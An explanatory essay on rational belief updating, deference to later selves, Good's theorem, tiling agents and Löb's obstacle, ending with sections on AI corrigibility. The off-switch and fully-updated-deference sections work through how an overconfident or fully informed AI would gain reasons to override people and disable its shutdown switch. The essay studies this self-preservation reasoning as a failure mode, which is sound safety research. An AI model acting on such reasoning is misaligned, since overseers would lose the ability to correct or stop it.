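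Augenblick and Rabin tested how people change their beliefs in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measured movement by squaring each change in a person's credence and adding up the results. They measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. If a person's expected later credence always equals her present one, her expected movement must equal the expected fall in her uncertainty. Researchers can therefore run the test with only a series of credences, without knowing what evidence the person saw.

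Suppose the reasoner with the large number gives its verdict and then learns the answer. Its uncertainty starts at 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, and ends at zero, so its average movement should also be 0.2475.

| | Average movement on reaching the verdict | Average movement on learning the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 0.243 | 0.147 | 0.390 |
| With correction | 0.1225 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |

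Without correction, the reasoner moves its credence too far and has to move it back whenever it was wrong. A person who keeps changing her mind also moves too much. Each swing between 0.4 and 0.6 adds 0.04 to her movement and leaves her as uncertain as before, so seven swings exceed what reflection allows even for someone who starts at one half and ends up certain.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to credences from individual forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market. On average, the individuals' credences moved more than the drop in their uncertainty justified. The average doesn't show which changes of mind were too large, and overreactions may have hidden some underreactions. To correct her next change of mind, a forecaster would need a record of her own past credences.

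## When to let the later self decide

Someone who may fail to correct their later credences can still decide now whether to act on them. The reasoner with the large number, for example, can decide before it starts work whether to act on whatever it later concludes. The right choice depends on the decision at stake as well as on the reasoner, because overconfidence can be harmless in one bet and lead to a large loss in another.

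### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. A reasoner that will conditionalize on what it sees should expect to do at least as well by looking at the evidence before it chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this proof in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

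The proof is short. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of looking, and let U(a | Eₖ) be the expected utility of option a given result Eₖ. A reasoner that chooses now has to pick one option for all the results, so the best it can expect is

maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × U(a | Eₖ)

If it looks first, it can pick the best option for each result, and it expects

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ U(a | Eₖ)

The second figure cannot be smaller, because the reasoner can pick the same option whatever it sees. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income and can set taxes separately in each state. It can always do at least as well as with one national system.

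### Two bets on the large number

The reasoner with the large number has a credence of 0.45 that the number is prime, and considers the verdicts "prime" and "composite" equally likely. Its credence that the number is prime is 0.8 given the verdict "prime" and 0.1 given the verdict "composite". Without correction, its final credence will be 0.99 or 0.01.

Suppose someone offers it a bet that wins 1 if the number is prime and loses 1 if it is composite. Accepting now is worth 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, so it would decline and get 0. If it thinks first and accepts only after the verdict "prime", the plan is worth

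0.5 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.30

Its overconfidence does no harm here, because it would accept or decline in the same cases if it corrected its verdict.

Now suppose the bet still wins 1 but loses 9, so that it is worth accepting only at a credence above 0.9. After "prime", the uncorrected later self is at 0.99 and accepts. By the reasoner's present credences, letting it do so is worth

0.5 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9) = −0.50

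The corrected later self is at 0.80, so it declines and loses nothing.

Overconfidence can also make the reasoner turn down a good bet. If the bet loses only 0.05, the reasoner should accept it even after the verdict "composite", but at a credence of 0.01 it will refuse.

| Loss if composite (the win is always 1) | Best choice now | Think first, uncorrected | Think first, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
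| 0.05 | 0.4225 | 0.395 | 0.4225 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Letting the corrected later self decide is never worse than making the best choice now. Correcting a verdict has the same effect as conditionalizing on it, so Good's theorem applies. The theorem does not apply to the uncorrected later self, which does worse than the best choice now in two of the three bets.

### What changes when the evidence is only thought

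Good's proof relies on several assumptions:

- Looking is free. Thinking takes time, which usually has other uses.
- Looking does not affect what the options are worth. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. Thinking cannot change whether a number is prime, but it could ruin a handstand for the yoga student whose success depended on her confidence.
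- The reasoner is certain that it will conditionalize and then choose the best option. The reasoner with the large number is not, unless it can count on correcting its verdict.
- It can list the possible results, and it will learn exactly one of them. A mathematician about to think for an hour has no such list.

The last assumption can fail for ordinary evidence too. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a summary that names the villain. They would learn who the villain is, but also that they now know this, which spoils the novel. Schwarz thinks that in realistic cases people who learn something always also learn that they now know it, so the things one might learn never divide up the possibilities in the way the proof requires.

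Skyrms shows that the reflection principle can replace conditionalization and the list. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best option at credence p. For the even bet, V(p) is 0 up to p = 0.5 and 2p − 1 after that. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p, and V is the highest of these lines at each p, so its graph can only bend upwards. The average of V over the possible later credences is therefore at least as high as V at their average. By reflection, the average later credence equals the present credence, so thinking first looks at least as good as choosing now.

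The argument also uses reflection to ensure that the present and later selves agree on what the chosen option is worth. Without that agreement, the average later valuation means little. After the verdict "prime", the uncorrected reasoner will value the bet that loses 9 at 0.99 − 0.09, or 0.90. Its average later valuation of the plan is 0.45, but by its present credences the plan is worth −0.50.

This argument does not depend on how the credences change. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, and Skyrms's version also covers a sudden insight that matches no describable evidence. But the result applies only to a reasoner that satisfies reflection, so it cannot justify trusting a later self that the reasoner expects to be overconfident.

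### Trust, a weaker condition than reflection

A reasoner doesn't need to satisfy reflection to let a later self decide, because some later selves make good decisions without knowing their own credences. Zollman and Dorst's non-introspective agent violated reflection, yet she expected her later credences to serve her at least as well as her present ones in any decision. Other later selves that don't know their own credences do badly, like the one that has glanced at the unmarked clock and favours the wrong answer about whether the hand is at an odd number. Ahmed and Salow consider two 60-cent tickets on such a clock, one that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number and one that pays $1 if it is at an even number.

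Before looking, you should buy neither ticket, since each costs 60 cents and is worth only 50 cents to you. If you look, you will be 2/3 confident of the wrong answer, so you will buy the losing ticket and lose your 60 cents. You can work this out in advance, so you should refuse to look.

Noticing which ticket you want and buying the other one is an obvious remedy, but it does not help in a variant that Ahmed and Salow describe. The glance now lasts slightly longer if the hand is at an odd number, long enough to show its exact position, but you cannot tell a longer glance from a shorter one. You will want the "odd" ticket either way, so wanting it is no evidence of where the hand is. You gain 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half, an average loss of 10 cents. Someone might object that evidence cannot work like this because people can always tell what their evidence is.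 Ahmed and Salow answer that this is far from obvious, and that "look before you leap" should not depend on it if the saying is a platitude.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, find the condition that separates the good cases from the bad ones. They say that you defer to someone's credences if you would give that person power of attorney, meaning that you would rather have any decision made with those credences than with your own. The other person can be your later self. Their starting point is Dorst's condition, Trust. Applied to a later self, its simplest form is

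P₀(q | P₁(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that your later credence in q will be at least t, your current credence in q should be at least t. The full principle requires the same of conditional credences. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is similarly one-sided.

A still stronger version, Total Trust, replaces the claim q with any quantity X, such as the payoff of a bet:

E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

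Here E₀ is the present expectation and E₁ is the later one. Dorst and colleagues prove that you satisfy Total Trust exactly when, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by following the other credences as by choosing any option yourself.

The large number illustrates one half of the proof. Conditional on its later credence being at least 0.99, the reasoner gives the number only a 0.8 probability of being prime, so it violates Trust. If its later self is offered a choice between 98 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, it will take the ticket after the verdict "prime", even though the present self values the ticket at only 80 cents. Any failure of Total Trust leads to a similar choice between X and a fixed sum just below t.

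A small example shows how Total Trust can hold without reflection. Suppose another reasoner has a credence of 0.5 that some number is prime. If it is prime, an hour's work will take its credence to 0.9, and if it is composite, to 0.2. Its expected later credence is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

so it violates the expectation form of reflection. It violates the full principle too, because if it learned that its later credence would be 0.9, it would know that the number was prime. The later self cannot make this inference, since it is not certain what its own credence is. When its credence is 0.9, it is only 90% confident of that.

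This reasoner should still let its later self decide, because its present self would do no better on any bet that the number is prime. Both selves decline a bet worth accepting only at credences above 0.9, and both accept one worth accepting even at 0.2. In between, the later self accepts exactly when the number is prime.

Dorst had conjectured that Trust was enough to guarantee this for all decisions, but Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample. In it, you give three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble gains 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect it to lose 0.26. You satisfy Trust towards an expert whose credences depend on which possibility is actual, yet in all three the expert expects the gamble to gain at least 0.3 and would accept it for you. Trust doesn't rule this out because it constrains only credences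 in claims, and no single claim corresponds to this gamble.

Total Trust also gives a precise sense in which you can expect your later credences to be a good guide. For any one quantity, it holds exactly when you expect the later estimate to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, unless you are sure the two will be the same. This result depends on counting many measures as reasonable. If you cared only about squared distance from the truth, you could expect an expert to be more accurate than you and still have good reason not to let the expert decide everything. The result also applies to one quantity at a time, so you can trust a forecaster about next week's rain without letting the forecaster make unrelated decisions for you.

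### The price of further thought

The discussion so far assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to do, and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to work by James Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the theory as assuming that the reasoner knows what each action will lead to but not how good that outcome is. A chess player, for example, can see where a move puts her pieces but not whether it wins.

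Let μᵢ be the reasoner's present estimate of the utility of action i, and μᵢ′ its estimate after one more computation, which costs c. The reasoner has not done the computation yet, so it treats μᵢ′ as a random quantity. If it will act straight afterwards, the computation is worth

E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ − c

For the even bet on the large number, this is 0.30 − 0 − c, so the reasoner should think first if thinking costs less than 0.30. More generally, a plan that stops after N computations, where N can depend on their results, is worth the expected value of the best final estimate minus cN.

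Hay and colleagues prove that the best plan's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the even bet, knowing whether the number is prime would be worth 0.45. If each step of thought lowers the payoff by c = 0.01, the best plan therefore takes at most 45 steps on average. In some problems, though, the number of steps it might take on a particular occasion has no limit. Suppose an action succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the reasoner runs simulations to find out which. It can be right to continue each time the simulated successes and failures are equal, however often that happens.

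The formula's reliability depends on the later estimates. Hay and colleagues define these as what the reasoner now expects given the results of its computations, so reflection holds by definition. If the reasoner with the large number used its uncorrected estimates instead, it would assign a value of 0.45, before costs, to thinking about the bet that loses 9, and would spend effort on thinking that could lead it to a bad decision.

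Looking only one step ahead also makes a reasoner stop too early, because it can take more than one computation to change its mind. Suppose the reasoner corrects its verdicts and has a second quick method that is independent of the first and equally reliable. In the bet that loses 9, one verdict of "prime" raises its credence only to 0.80, so it would decline whatever the first method returned, and the one-step formula gives running that method a value of zero. But two verdicts of "prime" would raise its credence to about 0.95, enough to accept. The plan of running the second method whenever the first returns "prime" is worth about 0.19 before costs. It uses 1.5 tests on average, so it is worth starting if each test costs less than about 0.13. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best plan does too, so the rule errs only by stopping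 too early.

The value of thinking about one option can also depend on the other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another 0.25 or 1.75. The reasoner can spend effort to find out either value. If it has no other decent option, it should examine the first action, because it would still choose the second after learning that it was worth only 0.25. If a third action is certain to be worth 1, it should examine the second. A reasoner therefore cannot give each line of thought a fixed score and always follow the highest.

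Later work treats the whole problem as a sequence of choices. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes the states as beliefs and the actions as computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation by assuming that the reasoner will continue optimally afterwards, which avoids the one-step mistake. That value is usually too hard to calculate. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) lists approximations, including the one-step rule and a method that splits the problem into smaller ones, each comparing one action with its best alternative.

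### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. A reasoner that always checked whether an estimate was worth making would first have to check whether that check was worth making, and so on, so it would never reach the original problem.

A case that Hay and colleagues solve exactly shows how much work it can take to decide when to stop deliberating. A reasoner is choosing between an action of known value and one with an unknown success rate. It can simulate the uncertain action, but each simulation subtracts c from its payoff. The best plan runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 if c is 0.001. But to work out exactly when to stop, the reasoner has to consider every tally of successes and failures it might reach, about 31,000 in all. This work is worthwhile if each simulation is slow or the decision is critical. Otherwise the reasoner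 could spend more effort deciding when to stop than running the simulations.

The regress ends only when the reasoner follows some rule without first calculating whether to follow it. The rule can be crude, like looking one step ahead, or the reasoner can work out a better one in advance and use it for many similar decisions. The reasoner can then judge the rule by its results, but has no guarantee that finding it was worth the effort.

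### Binding oneself in advance

Ulysses is the standard example of someone who should not let his later self decide. In Skyrms's telling, he tries to avoid hearing the Sirens' song and makes sure that he cannot act on it if he does hear it.

Binding can make sense even when thinking would not distort one's judgment. Schwarz imagines that a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. A friend then hands you a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. You can expect to get the dollar if you leave the note unread, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it.

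Thinking can also prevent a decision. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon predicts which of two boxes you will take and puts money under the other. If she predicts B, she puts $1,000 under A, and if she predicts A, she puts $1,100 under B. Whenever you lean towards one box, the other starts to look better. You cannot toss a coin, because she will boil you in oil if she catches you choosing at random. Each further round of thought seems informative and harmless, but someone who always took another round would never choose. Good's theorem does not justify deliberating forever, because it compares choosing now with choosing later, not with never choosing. Skyrms concludes that a reasoner should judge its whole strategy for deliberating, and that it may be best to pick a box at once. In less hostile cases, a time limit with a default choice guarantees a decision.

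The reasoner with the large number needs a narrower restriction. If a bet wins 1 or loses L, accepting it after the verdict "prime" is worth 0.4 − 0.1L by the reasoner's current credences, which is negative once L exceeds 4. The reasoner could therefore commit to refusing any bet that risks more than four times what it can win, and leave the rest to its later self. But if it has underestimated itself and its "prime" verdicts are actually right 95% of the time, refusing the bet that loses 9 gives up an expected gain of 0.25.

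The reasoner could instead commit to accepting that bet only if the second method also returns "prime". By its present credences, this commitment has an expected value of about 0.19 before subtracting the cost of the tests, compared with 0 for refusing the bet and −0.50 for leaving the choice to its uncorrected later self. But it has to commit before it starts testing, because once the first verdict has raised its credence to 0.99, a verdict of "composite" from the second method would lower that credence only to about 0.93, and it would still accept the bet. It would therefore conclude that the second test was worth nothing, and skip it.

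## Trusting a successor and accepting correction from outside

The reasoner with the large number could restrict its later self by committing to run a second test. A program that can edit its own code could even replace its later self with a different reasoner. It would then have to decide whether to trust a successor that may think better than it does.

### Judging a successor one cannot predict

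Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed this problem in a 2013 draft, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* summarizes. They wanted an agent that would approve successors very similar to itself, with the same goals and the same standards for approving their own successors. Such agents "tile" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

The agent cannot check a successor by working out everything it will do. If a chess player could predict every move of a program she was writing, she could play as well as the program. She has to trust it for more general reasons, such as knowing how it searches for good moves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean Principle and credits it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The principle rules out some easy solutions, such as the "reflective oracles" described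 by researchers at MIRI, which are imaginary devices that let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, an outline of his research plans, Demski objects that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as a version of arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The agent doesn't know which action b the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will first have found a proof in T that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs one more principle:

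if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

Anyone who trusts T would accept this. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some sentence φ, then T proves φ. An agent that could prove the principle for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "If T proves L, then φ". The diagonal lemma, which produced the sentence π earlier, also guarantees that L exists. The argument has four steps.

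1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". From these two it derives φ.
2. T can follow step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It can therefore prove "if T proves L, then φ", which is L.
4. T has now proved L, so by step 1 it also proves φ.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. A theory T₃ can include the assumption that T₂ proves only truths, and T₂ can include the same assumption about T₁. An agent that uses T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂, and that successor can approve one that uses T₁. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and soon a generation can no longer approve a successor.

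The designers could order the agent to accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T. The agent would then make an exception to its own standard, since it would have no proof that the successor's actions were safe. It also could not move to a better theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which a program accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove that it is safe itself. After a small change, the program regains its trust in itself.

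### Why probabilities may help

Demski and his co-authors credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor, for example, trusts its later credences about every sentence in the long run, within the limits of the soft edge, but this trust does not lead it to believe every sentence.

The sentence in Löb's proof has a probabilistic counterpart: "If my credence in this sentence is at least 0.9, then 1 = 2". Since 1 = 2 is false, this is equivalent to "My credence in this sentence is below 0.9". As with the earlier sentence about 0.8, an inductor's credence settles near the threshold, so it never has to accept that 1 = 2. A reasoner that acts only on proofs cannot settle in between, because T either proves L or does not.

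This escape is limited, because the inductor's trust is only approximate. The 2013 probabilistic reflection theorem has a similar limit, because its system cannot believe that it is exactly reflective. Demski nevertheless says in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and thinks that maximizing expected value describes agents better than proving each action safe.

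### Trust as not wanting to modify

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. The definition is relative to a set of possible modifications.

Trust of this kind can fail even if the later self's credences are faultless. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

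0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

Once it has seen heads, however, an agent that conditionalizes and then maximizes expected utility will keep its $10. The earlier self agrees with every credence the later self will have, but would still rewrite the later self to give up the $10. Good's theorem does not apply, because the $100 depends on what the agent would do after looking at the coin.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this conflict because the agent still chooses by its original prior after seeing heads, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of the theory. In UDT 1.1 the agent chooses a policy covering every possible observation at once, while in UDT 1.0 it chooses its response to one observation at a time.

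The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only fairness, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour are worth the same. Suppose a robot could solder its circuits today so that it will press a green button tomorrow. It could also pretend to solder them and then press the button anyway. By fairness, the two plans are equally good. Any plan that includes a rewrite can be matched in this way by one that doesn't, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some such assumption is needed, because an environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. Demski and colleagues think it would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk elsewhere, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

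They find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent using UDT 1.1 settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to rely on the reasoning of a later self.

UDT 1.0 does have later selves to rely on, but they can fail to coordinate. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that its other self presses red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red both times and gets $5. If it could, it would press green and rewrite its other self to do the same.

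The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. With this coordination assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But Demski and colleagues complain that the result relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

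### An agent that reasons about its own procedure

A third theorem gives UDT 1.0 better grounds for trusting itself. It makes these assumptions:

- A rewrite changes the response to exactly one observation and cannot force further rewrites.
- Making a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and then responding in the new way anyway.
- The agent is certain that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what they will be.
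- A later choice that is best when the agent considers it alone is also best when combined with a good choice now.
- If the agent leaves a later choice to its own calculation, it expects to do at least as well as with the best combination of particular choices it can now name.

The proof compares rewriting the later self with leaving it alone. A rewrite can do no better than the best combination of a present and a later action. By the last assumption, the agent expects its later calculation to do at least as well, so it expects no gain from fixing the answer in advance. The result is consistent with the Vingean Principle, because the agent relies on how its later self will choose without needing to know what it will choose.

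The last assumption largely rules out self-doubt. Suppose a chess program estimates that move A would win 60% of the time and move B 50%, and it will calculate tomorrow which to play. If it assigns a 20% chance to the calculation returning B by mistake, leaving the choice open gives it a 58% chance of winning (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%). It would do better to rewrite itself today so that it plays A. If tomorrow's calculation returned B only when B really was better, leaving the choice open would give it at least a 60% chance of winning, and it would have no reason to interfere.

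Demski and colleagues call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean Principle and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The complaint about the second theorem still partly applies to the third, because an agent with reason to doubt its own calculations does not satisfy the assumption. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 system could supply these without contradiction, but no ordinary program can compute that system.

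### Tiling without logical omniscience

These theorems give the agent a coherent prior, but a reasoner still working out the consequences of its beliefs has a poor prior. A logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything. If it followed UDT and kept every commitment those credences would have recommended, it would ignore most of what it had since calculated.

Demski and colleagues suggest treating calculations the way an updateless agent treats observations in a variant of counterfactual mugging. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor will consider only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias and pays as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor will instead average over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen,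 UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays. An updateless agent can therefore act as if it had learned something whenever doing so benefits it. This is difficult to extend to thought because it is unclear what counts as the observation, as with the mathematician's hour of thinking.

In the essay *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". He says that one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's supporters is what this prior should contain, including which mathematical truths. He suggests that an agent might keep both its prior and its current credences, so that neither has to serve the other's purpose.

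*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the assumption of logical omniscience from the third theorem. It first lets the agent underestimate its later calculation by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. For example, the chess program has an ε of 2 percentage points.

To make the error shrink, the paper then uses a type of agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023. The agent faces a long series of decisions and tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. Under further conditions, the agent's average preference for rewriting itself approaches zero. But the average can approach zero even if the agent badly wants to rewrite itself on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This is a serious limitation if a program needs only one opportunity to remove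 a safeguard.

One of the conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another. To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose that action X yields 0.9 if the agent does the better thing elsewhere and 0.2 if it does the worse thing, while action Y yields 0.8 or 0.1. X is better by 0.1 in either case. But if choosing X is a sign that the agent will do the worse thing elsewhere, and choosing Y is a sign that it will do the better thing, the agent values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8.

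The agent can avoid this condition by committing to explore every combination of actions infinitely often, but an ever smaller proportion of the time. Exploration was an obstacle in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, whose argument breaks down if an agent sometimes departs from the action it considers best. Here the departures become too rare to affect the average. Because of fairness, the agent can find out what a rewrite is worth by acting as if it had rewritten itself, without actually doing so. An agent that makes only one decision cannot use this method. The proof also does not cover a successor with its own separate credences, which is the case that matters for trust between two inductors.

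Demski has also relaxed the assumption that self-modification is a special kind of action whose effects are certain. His January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement.

### Leaving the off switch alone

The same definition of trust applies between an AI and the people who built it. An AI that trusts them has no incentive to interfere with their decisions, even a decision to change its goals or shut it down. Researchers call an AI that accepts such correction corrigible.

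Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell showed in 2016 how uncertainty could give an AI a reason to be corrigible. In their off-switch game, an AI is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, then

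E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the value of the AI's best choice on its own. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Letting the person decide is worth 6, because the person will prevent the loss. The inequality has the same form as Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free evidence.

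People also make mistakes. Let p be the AI's credence that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the person judges it wrongly. With the same payoffs, acting is worth 20p − 10 and letting the person decide is worth 10(p − e). The AI therefore prefers to act once p exceeds 1 − e, that is, once it is surer of the action than it is of the person's judgment. With e at 0.05, the values are:

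| AI's credence that the action is good | Act at once | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

An AI as overconfident as the reasoner with the large number would reach 0.99 when it should have stopped at 0.80. It would override the person, expecting to gain 0.4 but actually giving up 1.5 on average. The model protects people from an AI that is uncertain about what they want, but not from one that is wrongly certain.

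### Fully updated deference

The bottom row of the table illustrates an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The AI defers only because people know something it does not. Once it has learned everything it can from watching them, it has no reason to defer and will act on its own conclusions.

If the AI can foresee this, the problem starts earlier. Suppose its credence is 0.60 now, but after a month of studying people it could judge such actions with an error rate of only 1%. Acting on that later judgment would be worth 10 × (0.60 − 0.01), or 5.9, while letting the person decide today is worth 5.5. If a shutdown would interrupt its studies, the AI already has a reason to disable the switch. Its advantage would be larger if it could also find better ways than people could to achieve what they want.

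Making the AI's uncertainty permanent does not solve the problem. If nothing people do gives the AI evidence about which goal is right, their reaching for the off switch gives it none either. An AI that could never find out whether it should make paperclips or staples would not hand the decision over. It would probably make plenty of both, since that does fairly well on average.

An AI that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correction, but learning this correctly depends on starting with a prior that leads to the right answer. If its assumptions about how behaviour reveals people's wishes are wrong, more evidence can make it confident of the wrong goal. It would then resist attempts to change those assumptions, for the same reason that it would resist a change to its goal.

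Others have looked for a more cautious prior. A reader of an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, asked what would happen if most of the goals the AI considered likely favoured only a small set of outcomes and gave an enormous penalty for all others. The expected penalty might then outweigh what the AI could gain by taking its programmers apart to study them. In a further comment, someone wondered whether such an AI would be limited to small steps until it was more certain which outcomes to aim for. The caution depends on this uncertainty, so it would disappear once the AI thought it had identified the right outcomes.

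Demski's reply in *Seeking Collaborators* questions the assumption, also built into the off-switch game, that people know their own values. He wants a model in which an AI can align itself with people who are still uncertain what they value, and he suspects that such a model would solve the problem of corrigibility. The AI could not fully learn these values by studying people today, because people are still working them out. But it might try to predict what they would conclude and act on the prediction, unless the model gave it a reason to wait.

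### The hard problem of corrigibility

Another weakness of the off-switch calculation is that the AI does all of it. If it estimates people's error rate at 30% when the true rate is 5%, it will override them whenever its credence exceeds 0.70. If the designers make it unsure about the error rate, so that it considers 5% and 30% equally likely, it will use the average, 17.5%, and override people when its credence exceeds 0.825. Any doubt the AI can express as a probability goes into the same calculation and produces another threshold.

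Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* sets out the goal of building an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as an incomplete design that may contain mistakes. Even after calculating what its programmers' corrections would achieve, the agent would allow for an error in that calculation and let them make the corrections. The possible error "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over", so the agent could not average over it and continue. Soares and Fallenstein likewise treat error-tolerant designs as a separate topic from Vingean reflection.

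The doctor who had not slept faced a smaller version of this problem, because she would be correcting her diagnosis while still tired. She could ask a rested colleague and accept the answer. It is harder to explain why an AI should keep accepting outside correction after it has taken that correction into account and still disagrees. The AI would have to believe that whatever it concluded about its goal would be wrong, even after allowing for that belief, and that the only conclusion it could rely on was to stop. This is close to believing that it is an anti-expert, which a coherent reasoner that knows its own beliefs cannot do.

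Arbital suggests that corrigibility may have a simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. An AI might find this core by imagining that it was building another AI and could make mistakes, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. If researchers cannot state the principle formally, they would have to train it into the AI and test the result. But an AI that accepted correction while it was less capable than people might reinterpret the principle once it was more capable. The article therefore also recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI has no wish to remove, with the general principle as a backup.

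### Can a reasoner learn its reliability from experience?

Some readers doubted that any of this theory was necessary. In the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one described a chess program that records which of its rules for evaluating positions win the most games, and adjusts the rules accordingly. The program improves itself without proving anything about its successors. The reader saw no reason to consider a model based on formal proof more relevant to future AI than this one, or than any of perhaps 10 billion others, and suggested that it might be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like. Another reader pointed out that Löb's theorem has little bearing on humans, who are intelligent but do not rewrite themselves much.

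According to the 2013 post, testing does not suit changes that could be catastrophic, because each change would add its own risk. Suppose a program will rewrite itself 500 times and its designers want the total risk of disaster to stay below 5%. Each rewrite can then have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from tests alone, the designers would need about 30,000 test rewrites in a row without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real rewrites. A proof does not add a new risk with each rewrite, because every rewrite it covers is safe if its axioms are true. But if the axioms are false, all the rewrites may fail together.

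Demski and colleagues add that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because some of the consequences are always still to come. For this reason, they expect even the most realistic tiling theorems to limit self-modification.

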